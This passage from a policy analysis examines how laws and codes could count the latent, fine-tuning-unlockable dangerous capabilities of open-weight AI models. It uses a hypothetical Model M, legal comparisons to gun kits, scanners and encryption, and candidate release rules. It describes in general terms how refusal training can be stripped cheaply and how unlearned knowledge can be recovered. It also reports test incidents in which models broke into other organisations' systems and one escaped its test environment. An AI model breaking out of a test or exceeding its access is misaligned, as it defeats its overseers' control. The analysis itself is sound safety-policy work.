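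Matching misusers may also not be enough for open weights. METR's biology start-up isn't a misuse actor, yet an attacker could download the model it retrained. The Code deals with this indirectly, through the safety margin in Measure 4.1. Developers have to define levels of capability for each major risk and apply a margin when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. The margin must take into account:

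- capability improvements after the assessment;
- under-elicitation, and how accurate similar assessments have been in the past;
- the chance that someone gets round or disables the safeguards.

Samwald and colleagues don't attach a number to any of these. A single number would have been hard to defend because the margins estimated from *s1* varied widely between tests. But this leaves a lot to the developer, which chooses both the level and the margin. M's developer could set the level at 60 with a five-point margin and fail, or argue for a level of 75 with a ten-point margin and pass. It would have to justify its choice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and explain what conditions would invalidate that justification.

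Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be sufficiently robust under attack, including fine-tuning, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". Refusal training and output filters might meet this requirement when the model runs on the developer's own servers. For downloadable weights, refusals that can be removed for $10 seem unlikely to meet it, unless the developer can show that the risk is acceptable without them. Two of the Code's other safeguards, filtering the training data and delaying the release of the weights, are more useful for an open model.

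The developer also has to report to the AI Office how the risk with safeguards in place compares with the risk when the model is fully elicited. For M, the office would see at least both figures, 12 and 58. That would be a considerable improvement on a model card that gives only the 12, although the Code doesn't require the developer to report the cost of getting from 12 to 58.

Some of the Code's remedies work badly for open weights. If a risk becomes unacceptable, the developer may have to withdraw or recall the model, and the Commission can also ask for a recall, but this can't remove copies people have already downloaded. The Code does suggest some monitoring methods that suit open weights, such as watching software repositories and public forums. M's developer might learn this way that somebody has published a version scoring 70, but by then it could do little except warn people and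 change its plans for the next model.

### Comparisons with models already released

The Code also relies partly on marginal risk. Developers don't have to meet its security commitment for a model that is less capable than at least one downloadable model, since a thief would gain little by stealing that model. For this comparison, "model" means a single version, so someone's improved copy of M might count as the downloadable model and free other developers from having to protect their own weaker models. Samwald and colleagues don't discuss that case, and improving M on one specialist test wouldn't necessarily make it more capable overall.

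A second provision lets a developer do less testing if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has been through the full process or was on the market before the Code. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. It must also have no materially different way to cause harm and no other known difference that would materially increase the risk. The provision resembles OpenAI's argument that gpt-oss was safe because it was weaker than o3.

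This provision probably wouldn't allow a developer to justify open weights by comparison with a closed reference model. Anyone can fine-tune the open model, which adds new ways to cause harm even if the benchmark scores are identical. A comparison with another open-weight model is easier to defend, provided the developer knows enough about how that model was built and tested. But two models with equal scores on release could still respond very differently to fine-tuning on a thousand examples. Because the provision calls only for "light-weight" benchmarks, a developer could miss the difference unless it fine-tuned both.

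### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models itself, ask for changes or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

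The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and reports that developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their safety duties. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes one set of requests about safety, security, independent evaluations and post-release monitoring, and another sent to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data.

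OpenAI and Anthropic also had to answer questions about the incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, drawing on a Euronews report, reports that specialists doubt the Act covers these break-ins because it generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. A Commission official argued that the Act could apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. When the article appeared, the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty.

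That dispute concerns closed models, but its outcome could affect open ones. If officials can examine a developer's testing only after a model is on the market, they won't see the fine-tuning results for an open-weight model until people have already downloaded copies. The Code partly avoids this by requiring signatories to complete a full risk assessment and send the AI Office a report before they put a model on the market.

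According to Mätzler, the Commission has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that independent evaluators are still developing their methods and may at first use inconsistent ones. Two evaluators could therefore give M different scores in good faith, and the Commission has not yet publicly shown how it would decide between those scores.

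### Two American attempts to count later changes

The clearest legal definition of a latent capability was in US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and which is no longer in force. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs very well at seriously dangerous tasks, or "could be easily modified" to do so. The tasks included helping non-experts make biological weapons and enabling powerful cyberattacks. A model met the definition even if its developer added technical safeguards against such uses.

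The order's definition explicitly covers suppressed capabilities. It also covers learnable ones if they are easy enough to add, so it doesn't matter whether fine-tuning reveals knowledge or teaches it. If we take M's threshold of 60 as the level of serious danger and allow a safety margin, M's score of 58 after $1,000 of fine-tuning would probably count. A million-dollar training run probably isn't an easy modification, but the order gave no figure for how much money, time or skill an easy one could take. Laws on other convertible things, such as firearms, have the same difficulty with words like "readily".

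The definition also had less effect than its wording suggests. Companies had to report their work on dual-use foundation models to the government, along with the results of adversarial testing. But until officials set better criteria, this duty applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. M would have met the definition without having to be reported. The lower biological threshold would have covered the largest version of Evo 2, which took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, a month before Evo 2 came out. Under the EU's rules, a model of genetic sequences that can't produce language or images probably isn't a general-purpose model.

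California's legislature went further in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have made developers responsible for many later versions of their models. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Before releasing such a model, the developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither it nor its "derivatives" posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties. Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies that others had fine-tuned, up to a limit on the amount of fine-tuning.

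That limit was 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing more than $10 million. A model fine-tuned beyond it counted as a new model, and whoever fine-tuned it took on the duties. SB 1047's limit was fixed, while the European test depends on how much computation went into training the original model. If one company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, ten times as many as M, and another fine-tunes it with 5 × 10²⁵, the second company would have been responsible for the result under SB 1047. It would not normally become a provider under the European test, because the threshold is a third of the original training, or 10²⁶ operations.

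Both tests leave small-scale fine-tuning below their limits, but SB 1047 explicitly required the original developer to guard against the risks of such changes. For a model large enough to be covered, all four changes in M's table would therefore have been relevant, even the specialist training. Critics who develop open-weight models objected that nobody can guarantee what others will do with a downloaded model. The final bill required reasonable care rather than a guarantee, and developers had to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. It also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, which is a limited test of marginal risk.

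Even under a "reasonable care" standard, a court would have had to decide how much retraining a careful open-weight developer should have anticipated, with no agreed way to measure it. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

### State laws now in force or on the way

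California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, leaves most of these choices to developers. It applies to frontier models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and places its strictest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they set and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments before releasing a new frontier model.

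The law doesn't specify whether the assessment should cover the model as released, without refusals or after fine-tuning. It clearly applies to open weights, because it defines deployment to include making a model available for modification. A company could still adopt a framework that requires testing only the released version, and would be bound only by that weak standard. A company that promises to test for malicious fine-tuning, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, would have to keep that promise for any model large enough to be covered. This gives developers some reason to promise less, though outsiders can see from the published frameworks which companies have done so.

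SB 53 counts a company's own later fine-tuning towards a model's computing total. But someone who spends a few thousand dollars modifying a downloaded frontier model doesn't become a frontier developer, because the definition depends on how much computing that person has used or intends to use. Small modifications don't make anyone newly responsible in Europe either. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 doesn't explicitly make the original developer responsible for these modifications.

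New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its compute threshold is also 10²⁶ operations, and after the governor negotiated amendments, it closely follows California's approach of requiring published safety frameworks and incident reports. Neither law would apply to M, which took less than a third of that computing. The largest version of Llama 3 is also below the threshold. The threshold therefore excludes many open-weight models regardless of their latent capabilities.

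### The federal position on open weights

No federal statute replaced Executive Order 14110's definition. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged the release of open-weight models. The government's main check on advanced models in 2026 is a voluntary review before release, which excludes open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes the exclusion partly to the industry campaign in defence of open weights.

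MacCarthy's best example is Meta's Muse Spark models. Version 1.1, which is closed, reached the internet during a security test because of a contractor's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. When he wrote in August, Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. He thinks it would make no sense for publication to exempt the newer model from the review that applies to closed models.

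Supporters of the exclusion argue that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning or distillation, and that this is no reason to leave them out. He is right, but his reply doesn't address what the test should measure. If officials reviewed only M as released, they would get a score of 12 and learn almost nothing about the file that attackers would use. This is a good argument against reviewing safeguards alone, but not against removing the refusals first and testing what remains.

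MacCarthy also wants a ban on models that fail. US law can reach the large hosting sites and the big cloud companies, so people would have to get the weights and run them elsewhere. This would probably stop most ordinary users and some attackers. It would do less to stop someone who already has a copy and a suitable computer. MacCarthy accepts that facilities outside US jurisdiction are the main difficulty, and he proposes cooperating with China to address it.

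Export controls now apply to some closed models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers.

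The developer of an open-weight model couldn't have complied in this way. US export regulations also generally don't apply to published information and software. An earlier rule, which the Commerce Department announced in January 2025 and abandoned that May, would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models but not published ones. A company can therefore need a licence to let foreigners use a closed model with safeguards, even though anyone may download a published model that has none. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only if they apply at the right points. None of these controls gives officials a way to decide, before a developer publishes a model, how much of its latent capability should count.

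### China's rules for open models

China's binding rules mostly apply to services. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, cover companies that offer generated text, images and other content to the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop AI without offering such a service. The rules therefore apply less clearly to a company that only publishes weights than to one that runs a chatbot.

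The standards committee TC260 set out how to test these services in a 2024 technical document, which became the basis of a national standard in force since November 2025. Under the 2024 document, a company needs a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model has to refuse at least 95% of those it is tested on. The forbidden content ranges from political subversion to discrimination, and mostly poses a different kind of risk from weapons or hacking ability. The Chinese test counts a refusal as a success, whereas a refusal lowers M's score on a test of hazardous knowledge. A model could therefore pass the Chinese test and still be able to produce the content it refuses to produce.

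TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* of 2024, which isn't binding, warns that flaws in a base model can pass to the models people build from it. The 2024 testing document required companies that built services on someone else's model to use one already registered with the authorities. Both address what later developers inherit from the original model, but a rule on latent capability would also have to cover what they can add.

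China's proposed export ban on cyberattack tools would control capability more directly. If the final rule covers published weights, Chinese officials will have to decide whether a model that can help with cyberattacks but has been trained to refuse still counts as a cyberattack tool.

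## How does other law treat things that can be converted to a dangerous use?

Executive Order 14110 counted models that somebody could "easily" modify for dangerous tasks, but it gave no measure of ease. Lawmakers have had the same difficulty with guns, radios and encryption products. The test for guns in American law is how hard the conversion is. The American test for radio scanners is whether the user could make the change, and the test in export controls on encryption is whether the maker controls the switch. None of these laws mentions AI models, so applying them to Model M is only an analogy, and the results don't bind any court or agency.

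### Guns that "may readily be converted"

The US Gun Control Act of 1968 requires gun makers and dealers to hold licences, keep sales records, check buyers' backgrounds and mark guns with serial numbers. The Act defines a firearm as any weapon that uses an explosive to fire a projectile, is designed to do so, or "may readily be converted" to do so. The definition expressly includes starter guns, which normally fire blanks. It also includes a gun's frame or receiver, the part that houses the firing mechanism, even when a company sells it separately.

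In 1968 the equipment for making a reliable gun at home cost far too much for most people. 3D printing and stronger plastics later let companies sell kits of parts that buyers finish themselves, often without serial numbers or background checks. Police and other agencies sent about 1,600 of the resulting "ghost guns" for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) responded in 2022 with a rule covering kits that buyers can readily complete. ATF considers the time, ease, expertise, equipment and expense involved, and whether any other necessary parts are available, but the rule sets no specific limit on time or expense.

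In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court voted 7–2 to reject a claim that the Act could never cover kits or unfinished frames. Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion focuses on one kit, sold as "Buy Build Shoot". In an ATF test, someone who had never seen the kit used common tools and YouTube videos to make a working pistol from it in 21 minutes.

The kit had to be a "weapon", meaning an instrument of combat, and it had to be readily convertible. Gorsuch argued that people often use the name of a man-made thing for an unfinished one if its purpose is obvious, as when someone calls a box of parts from IKEA a table. To decide what "readily" meant, he looked at starter guns, which the Act treats as firearms. Because a person with no special knowledge can convert one in less than an hour with a tool from a hardware shop, that much work must count as ready conversion, and the kit takes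 no more.

A law on AI could use the same device by naming a known model and a known modification, and counting as present any ability that takes no more work to bring out than that modification did. That would be clearer than "easily modified", but it would only show that some abilities are covered, not where coverage ends. Gorsuch acknowledged this limit. He compared the problem to taking grains from a heap of sand until it is no longer a heap, and left the harder kits for later cases.

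The Supreme Court doesn't suggest that the Act covers every set of parts that could become a frame given "sufficient time, tools, and expertise", and ATF's rule excludes raw material such as an unformed block of metal. Firearms law avoids the triviality problem through these limits. The block of metal corresponds to a file of random numbers in the same format as M, because enough training could also turn that file into something dangerous.

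Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the majority but conceded that a business acting in good faith might struggle to tell which kits count. He was somewhat reassured that most of the penalties apply only to people who know they are breaking the law. Justice Sonia Sotomayor was less worried, because makers can ask ATF to classify a product. ATF had defended the word "readily" by pointing to an older law on machine guns, according to the extract in the Vermont Legislature's *DOJ and ATF Rules and Regulations Readily Converted Definition* (2024). Courts had repeatedly rejected claims that the word was too vague in that law. An AI regulator could also offer to classify models in advance, which would be especially useful for open weights because a developer who guesses wrong can't take the model back.

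Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that to convert something is to change it into something else, so an object that still needs converting into a frame isn't a frame yet. Harding and Sharadin reason similarly when they treat a fine-tuned model as a different model. But Thomas accepted that Congress could regulate convertible objects explicitly, as it had for weapons. He objected that the Act has no such wording for frames. His argument is a reason for a law to mention latent capabilities explicitly, more than a reason not to count them. Justice Samuel Alito's dissent was mainly about procedure, and he agreed that the Act covers a kit as nearly complete as "Buy Build Shoot".

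Thomas also objected that ATF could consider the tools, instructions and marketing that come with a part. He included pictures of two identical unfinished receivers, one of which came with drill bits and a jig to guide the drilling. ATF would regulate only that one. The majority left this question open. The same question would arise if M's developer published the thousand training examples alongside the weights. The weights would be the same, but anyone could now get M from 41 to 58 without finding the examples themselves. If the aim is to prevent harm, it would be strange to ignore the examples because they are in a separate file.

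The Justice Department decided to keep the rule's definition of frames and receivers, according to The Western Journal's *Trump DOJ Keeps Biden-Era Gun Rule*, but on 18 August 2026 a federal judge in Texas found the rule unconstitutional. He relied on the colonial tradition of making guns at home, according to Law360's *ATF's Ghost Gun Rule Found Unconstitutional By Texas Judge*, and also found a violation of due process, according to Hutchison (2026), *Court Blocks Biden’s “Ghost Gun” Rule*. The order protects the company Defense Distributed and members of the Second Amendment Foundation, according to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026). The argument from colonial gunsmithing has no obvious counterpart for AI, but a vague AI rule could also face a due process challenge.

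M would fail the first half of the firearms test, because a general-purpose model isn't an instrument of combat. Under a law that used only the second half, M would count if someone could readily bring it to 55, which is the threshold of 60 less a five-point margin. The version with refusal training reaches 58 for $1,000, and the main obstacles are finding the right examples and knowing how to use them, so it would probably count. The unlearned version probably would too, since it reaches 57 for the same money. The version trained on filtered data reaches only 30. It resembles a kit with essential parts missing, and probably wouldn't count unless the missing material became easy to get.

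### Scanners that the user can alter

In 1992 Congress wanted to stop people listening to mobile phone calls with scanners, which are radio receivers that search across many frequencies. Under the U.S. Code, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must refuse to authorise a scanner that can receive the cellular frequencies or is capable of "readily being altered by the user" to receive them. The FCC said in the Federal Register (1999) that its objective was to ensure that scanners do not receive signals on those frequencies.

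The Code of Federal Regulations' *Scanning receivers and frequency converters used with scanning receivers* gives examples of how a receiver might be readily altered, including clipping a component's leads to add the forbidden bands. Such an example is more useful to a manufacturer than a list of factors, because an engineer can check the circuit for it. The AI equivalent would be a list of modifications that a model has to withstand, such as using published software to remove its refusals, and the list would need frequent updating.

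The words "by the user" also specify whose skill matters, which the Gun Control Act doesn't do. If "the user" means an ordinary owner, a scanner that only a radio engineer could alter would pass. M's ordinary users could remove its refusals and reach 41, but many of them couldn't choose the thousand examples needed to reach 58. With a threshold of 55, the refusing and unlearned versions might therefore both pass, and the filtered version almost certainly would.

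The scanner rule's phrase "by the user" makes it too lenient for open weights, because an ordinary user can download a copy that an expert has altered. According to a U.S. House report, a 1997–98 House bill would have dropped that phrase. The bill would also have required the FCC to revise its rules as necessary in response to changes in "technology or behavior". Both changes would suit AI models, but the scanner rule still contains the phrase.

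The statute also has a clause on scanners that can be equipped with decoders. The closest AI counterpart is a model that lacks some knowledge but can use a document containing it, like the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*. A rule that counted everything a model could do with the right document would catch almost every capable model, so legislators would have to be much more careful with this clause than with the other two.

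Scanners are also easier to regulate than AI models because the forbidden ability has exact boundaries. A manufacturer can block a range of frequencies and leave the rest of the radio working. Developers may be able to do something similar with specialist knowledge of pathogens, but nobody can isolate programming knowledge that is useful only to attackers.

### Encryption with the switch turned off

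The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that agree on lists of weapons and sensitive civilian goods whose export they will control. The US Bureau of Industry and Security says the encryption controls it administers come from these lists. Some products contain encryption that the buyer can't use until the manufacturer enables it, so regulators have to decide whether dormant encryption counts under the controls.

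According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cryptographic Activation*, the main encryption control doesn't cover a product if nobody can use its encryption, or if the encryption stays off until it is activated through a secure mechanism the manufacturer built. The mechanism must be tied to one copy of the product, or to one customer with several copies. A digitally signed certificate or a licence key based on a serial number would qualify. If the mechanism isn't secure, the product is controlled even while its encryption is off. A product with a secure mechanism becomes controlled once someone activates the encryption.

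The version on the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's control list is especially clear. It exempts functions that are not yet active and "can only be activated or enabled" by secure means. The word "only" is important because securing one means of activation isn't enough if the function can also be activated by an insecure one.

Unlike the gun and scanner rules, which depend on how much work it takes to bring out the ability, this test depends on whether the function is already there and, if so, whether the maker decides who can turn it on. The developer of a closed model can meet a condition like this by keeping the model on its own servers and giving approved customers access to a version with fewer refusals.

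An open-weight model that refuses dangerous requests would fail the test, since people can remove the refusals without a key from the developer. Even if M's developer locked its hazardous knowledge with a password and gave the password only to approved laboratories, other people could get at the knowledge by fine-tuning, as Greenblatt and colleagues did with their locked models.

A model that has undergone unlearning would usually fail as well, because unlearning leaves most of the knowledge in the weights, as Deeb and Roger found, and the developer cannot control who recovers it. A model trained on properly filtered data would pass because it has nothing to activate. Teaching it the missing material is more like installing new encryption software than switching on encryption the manufacturer supplied.

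But the test would count only what was in M beforehand. It would count the 41 that M reaches without refusals, and the 58 only to the extent that the thousand examples drew out existing knowledge. Regulators would therefore need to separate what the examples revealed from what they taught, which is difficult. The gun and scanner tests avoid this problem because they don't depend on where the ability came from.

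The table applies the three tests to the versions of M and to two more invented cases where the tests' results differ more sharply. "Counts" means that the law would treat the model as already having the dangerous ability.

| Model | Gun test: readiness only | Scanner test: ordinary user | Encryption test: maker's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| M with refusal training | Probably counts | Doubtful; 41 is easy, but 58 takes skill | Counts, for knowledge already in the weights |
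| M after unlearning | Probably counts | Doubtful, for the same reason | Counts, for knowledge still in the weights |
| M trained on filtered data | Probably doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| A model that lacks the knowledge but can learn it for $3 | Counts if the data is easy to get | Counts if ordinary users can do it | Doesn't count |
| A model with a hidden ability that costs $1 million to bring out | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Counts |

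The last two rows are the most informative. The encryption test would pass a model that anyone could make dangerous for $3 and fail one that only a rich organisation could make dangerous. That makes sense if the question is what the developer shipped, but it is a poor way to limit harm. The gun test limits harm better, but its result can change whenever someone publishes a better method or a useful dataset.

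### Where the comparisons break down

Buyers of gun kits have to finish each gun separately. At 21 minutes each, 19,000 kits would take about 6,650 hours. Digital gun designs can be copied as freely as model weights, but someone still has to make each gun. A model has to be converted only once, and 19,000 people can then download the result. If one group spends $1 million converting the filtered version of M and 10,000 people use the new weights, the conversion costs $100 per user, and users outside the group pay nothing.

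The difficulty of conversion therefore limits the danger from guns more than the danger from models. A kit that takes a skilled machinist a week to convert may never arm many criminals, because few criminals have that skill. For a model, the relevant question is whether anyone with the skill and money is likely to convert it and share the result. Sharing also undermines the encryption rule's condition that activation apply to one copy or one customer, because even if a developer could build a secure key for open weights, an approved customer could publish an unlocked copy.

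Conversion also gets cheaper over time. The Gun Control Act has worked fairly well despite this, because "readily" can cover kits in the 2020s that nobody could have sold in 1968. When methods improve, ATF can classify the next product differently and stop unlicensed sales, although guns already sold remain in circulation. If the cost of bringing filtered M to 70 halved every year (an invented rate), it would fall from $1 million to about $1,000 in ten years. By then M might count as readily convertible under the law, but the developer could not withdraw it. An open-weight rule therefore has to rely on an estimate, made before release, of how easy conversion will become, while the gun and scanner rules mostly leave that question to later revision.

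Models raise a different problem because they have many lawful uses. Gorsuch could say that the purpose of the "Buy Build Shoot" kit was obvious, and the Act excludes industrial tools that fire projectiles with an explosive because a firearm must be a "weapon". M has no single purpose. It is closer to the product in an earlier firearms case that Thomas discusses, in which a company sold a pistol with a conversion kit that the buyer could use to make a short-barrelled rifle, a heavily regulated weapon. Three justices found the law ambiguous because the kit had various possible uses, and they resolved the doubt in the company's favour. Two more agreed with the result for other reasons.

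Justice Thomas argued that if the law treats an object as whatever it can readily become, millions of owners of the AR-15, a popular semi-automatic rifle, might have illegal machine guns. A lower-court judge had noted that people can turn any AR-15 into a machine gun with cheap pieces of metal, even coat hangers. The Supreme Court majority answered that a different statute with different wording covers machine guns, and that the government had disclaimed any such reading. Thomas's worry applies more strongly to AI models, because the same general skills support so many harmful and harmless uses. Without limits in the statute, a test based on ready conversion could cover most strong open models. A legislature can likewise limit an AI law through its wording, by specifying the dangerous tasks and the level of ability.

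The consequences of being covered also differ. A kit that counts as a firearm can still be sold, but the seller must have a licence, put a serial number on the kit and run a background check on the buyer. Exporting encryption that counts may require permission. These burdens are moderate, so a regulator can reasonably define convertibility broadly. But under the rule for M, a model that counts can't be released with open weights at all. A background check on the first person to download it would be little use, because that person could pass the file on to anyone.

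## Where should the line be drawn for open-weight models?

Nobody can recall Model M once it is public, so a regulator has to decide before release which of its scores counts. There are six main candidate rules. To compare them, suppose M's testers have a budget of $10,000 but reach only 58, because spending beyond the first $1,000 adds nothing. Suppose also that people can already download a rival open-weight model, R, which reaches 66 on the same budget.

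| Rule | What the regulator counts | M's score | Threshold of 60 | With a five-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As-released | The file as published | 12 | Release | Release |
| Safeguards-off | The file without its refusals | 41 | Release | Release |
| Fixed-budget | What a stated actor could unlock for $10,000 | 58 | Release | No release |
| Worst-case | The most a well-resourced actor could extract | 70 or more | No release | No release |
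| Marginal-risk | What M adds to models people already have | 58, against R's 66 | Release | Release |
| Downstream | Nothing about M; the law covers modifiers, hosts and uses | None | Release | Release |

The safety margin affects the result only under the fixed-budget rule. People who prefer different rules among the other five will disagree about M even if they agree on every measurement.

### The file with and without its refusals

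The as-released rule is the easiest to apply because testers score only the file the developer released, and anyone who alters it is responsible for the alteration. The rule also treats open and closed models alike. MacCarthy similarly argues that companies should reduce the foreseeable risks of a model's ordinary use whether or not they publish its weights.

For some harms, it is right to test the model as released. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company assessed Inkling, an open-weight model it released in 2026. One of the four outside organisations involved tested how Inkling treats users at risk of suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Few of these users will modify a model, so the released version is what matters to them.

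For weapons knowledge, the worry is about the few people who will modify the model. M's score of 12 is almost no guide to the capability they would have, since they could raise it to 41 for $10. MacCarthy's answer is that people strip safeguards from closed models too, but a closed model's provider can watch for this and close the account.

The safeguards-off rule deals with that problem with little effort and doesn't require anyone to guess who the attackers are. In a test of this kind, Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and found that they gave no help with weapons or hacking beyond what existing open models offered. The company calls this a study of worst-case capabilities, which seems overstated because it trained the model only to comply, whereas OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to be good at biology and hacking.

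M passes the safeguards-off rule by 19 points, but $1,000 of fine-tuning would raise its score by 17. A regulator could raise the margin to 19, which would be just enough to stop M. But it would also stop a model that scored 41 without refusals and hardly improved with fine-tuning, so its developer would get no credit for making it hard to improve.

### What a stated actor could unlock

Under the fixed-budget rule, a regulator names an attacker and a sum of money, and testers find out how far that attacker could get. No organisation seems to have proposed exactly this, but several do something similar. For gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed an attacker with a seven-figure budget, and the EU's Code of Practice has developers write scenarios about likely misusers. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) says that any analysis of misuse should start by identifying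 the malicious actors and their resources, because a lone hacker and a state will use different methods.

The best argument for the rule is that it gives developers a reason to use safeguards that last. The version of M trained on filtered data scored 30 after $1,000 of fine-tuning and 70 after $1 million. If its score rises evenly with each tenfold increase in spending, it reaches about 43 at $10,000, so it passes even with the five-point margin. The version that only refuses fails at 58. In this example, filtering the data doesn't change the result under any of the other rules, because both versions score 12 as released and 70 in the worst case, and both pass with their refusals removed.

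One objection is that the budget figure is arbitrary. M scores 58 for an attacker with $10,000 and 70 for one with $1 million, who could also publish the result. A defender of the rule can answer that the budget should match what people likely to improve the model and share it would spend, and that they may not be the people likely to misuse it. This makes the choice less arbitrary, but someone must still judge who is likely to improve and share the model.

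### The most a well-resourced actor could extract

Tse and colleagues recommend the worst-case rule in Concordia AI and Z.ai's joint framework. They would judge a closed model by how it behaves in the service its developer runs. For an open model, they would count the strongest capabilities that a well-resourced actor could bring out by fine-tuning the weights. The framework covers only models close to the frontier in risky fields.

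They distinguish four tiers of actor. The last column applies these to M.

| Actor | What they can do | M's likely score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run the model with published jailbreaks and ready-made tools | Up to 41 |
| Skilled developers | Fine-tune or edit it on one machine with public tools | About 58 |
| Professional teams | Fine-tune the whole model and build agents around it | 58 to 70 |
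| Well-resourced actors | Draw on expertise, data and computing comparable to a developer's | 70 or more |

Tse and colleagues think the interaction between the tiers matters more than any single tier, because ordinary users can download models that a professional team has altered. A regulator who counted only what ordinary users can do themselves would therefore miss most of the danger.

They also want a lower threshold for the as-released capability of open models than for closed ones, but they don't say how much lower. Regulators who adopt this idea should avoid counting the same danger twice. M's score of 70 already includes what fine-tuning adds, so lowering the threshold from 60 to 45 as well would penalise M again for being easy to fine-tune. A lower threshold makes more sense when testers have only the as-released score and need to allow for what they didn't measure. Some reduction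 might still be reasonable even with a worst-case score, because nobody can monitor how people use a downloaded model.

In the framework, the threshold also depends on how well society can withstand an attack. Tse and colleagues accept that the same model could be above the threshold in one society and below it in another. This works for a product that a company launches country by country, but a downloadable file reaches every country at once, including those with the weakest defences, so it isn't clear which country's resilience the developer should use.

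The top tier poses a harder problem. An actor with resources comparable to those of M's developer could spend $100 million training a model like M from scratch and wouldn't need M. What such an actor could eventually get M to do is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous it is to publish M. The worst-case rule needs a spending limit well below the cost of building a new model, which makes it a fixed-budget rule with a large budget.

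Tse and colleagues could reply that their framework doesn't simply forbid every model with a high worst-case score. It has three zones:

- In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning, and the developer can publish the weights.
- In the yellow zone, the developer releases the model in stages or limits access, for example to vetted researchers or to customers who use it on the developer's servers.
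- In the red zone, the model has crossed a red line in some field, and the developer suspends the release.

M can't be green, because a version scoring 70 would be over the threshold of 60. M is red if 60 is a red line and yellow if 60 is an early warning, in which case its developer could still offer it as a service. Z.ai took a similar approach with GLM-5.3, released in August 2026. According to the framework, the company first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled conditions, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

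### Counting only what the release adds

Under the marginal-risk rule, M can go out because R already has. Refusing M would cost its legitimate users something, while an attacker could simply download R. Kapoor and colleagues developed this idea into a method with six steps:

1. Name the threat, the people behind it and their resources.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
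3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

When they checked seven earlier misuse studies against these steps, they found the analysis incomplete in six. They conclude only that these six studies don't by themselves show that open models add to the risk, not that the studies were wrong. In their own preliminary analysis, they found a considerable added risk from sexual images of people made without their consent, because people can fine-tune an image model to depict a particular person, and a low added risk from automated searches for software flaws.

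The judgement about software flaws dates from February 2024 and is no longer reliable. According to Thinking Machines, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser. A future open model with that ability would add a great deal of risk.

Marginal risk became the usual way to discuss open models. NTIA's 2024 report to the US government took the same approach and recommended monitoring the risks instead of restricting weights at that point. By January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a high-level consensus had formed around this approach. In the more cautious 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that estimating how a release will change the risk is complex because it depends on the context. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their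 own method covers only known risks and cannot weigh the added risk of a release against its added benefits.

R's 66 and M's 58 also have to come from equally good elicitation. OpenAI's comparison didn't meet this standard, because it fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the rival models. Two models may also differ in ways that a score doesn't show. If R needs a rack of servers and M runs on a laptop, M could add risk despite scoring lower. For Inkling, Thinking Machines considered whether the model's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of adapting it, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

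### How far open models trail closed ones

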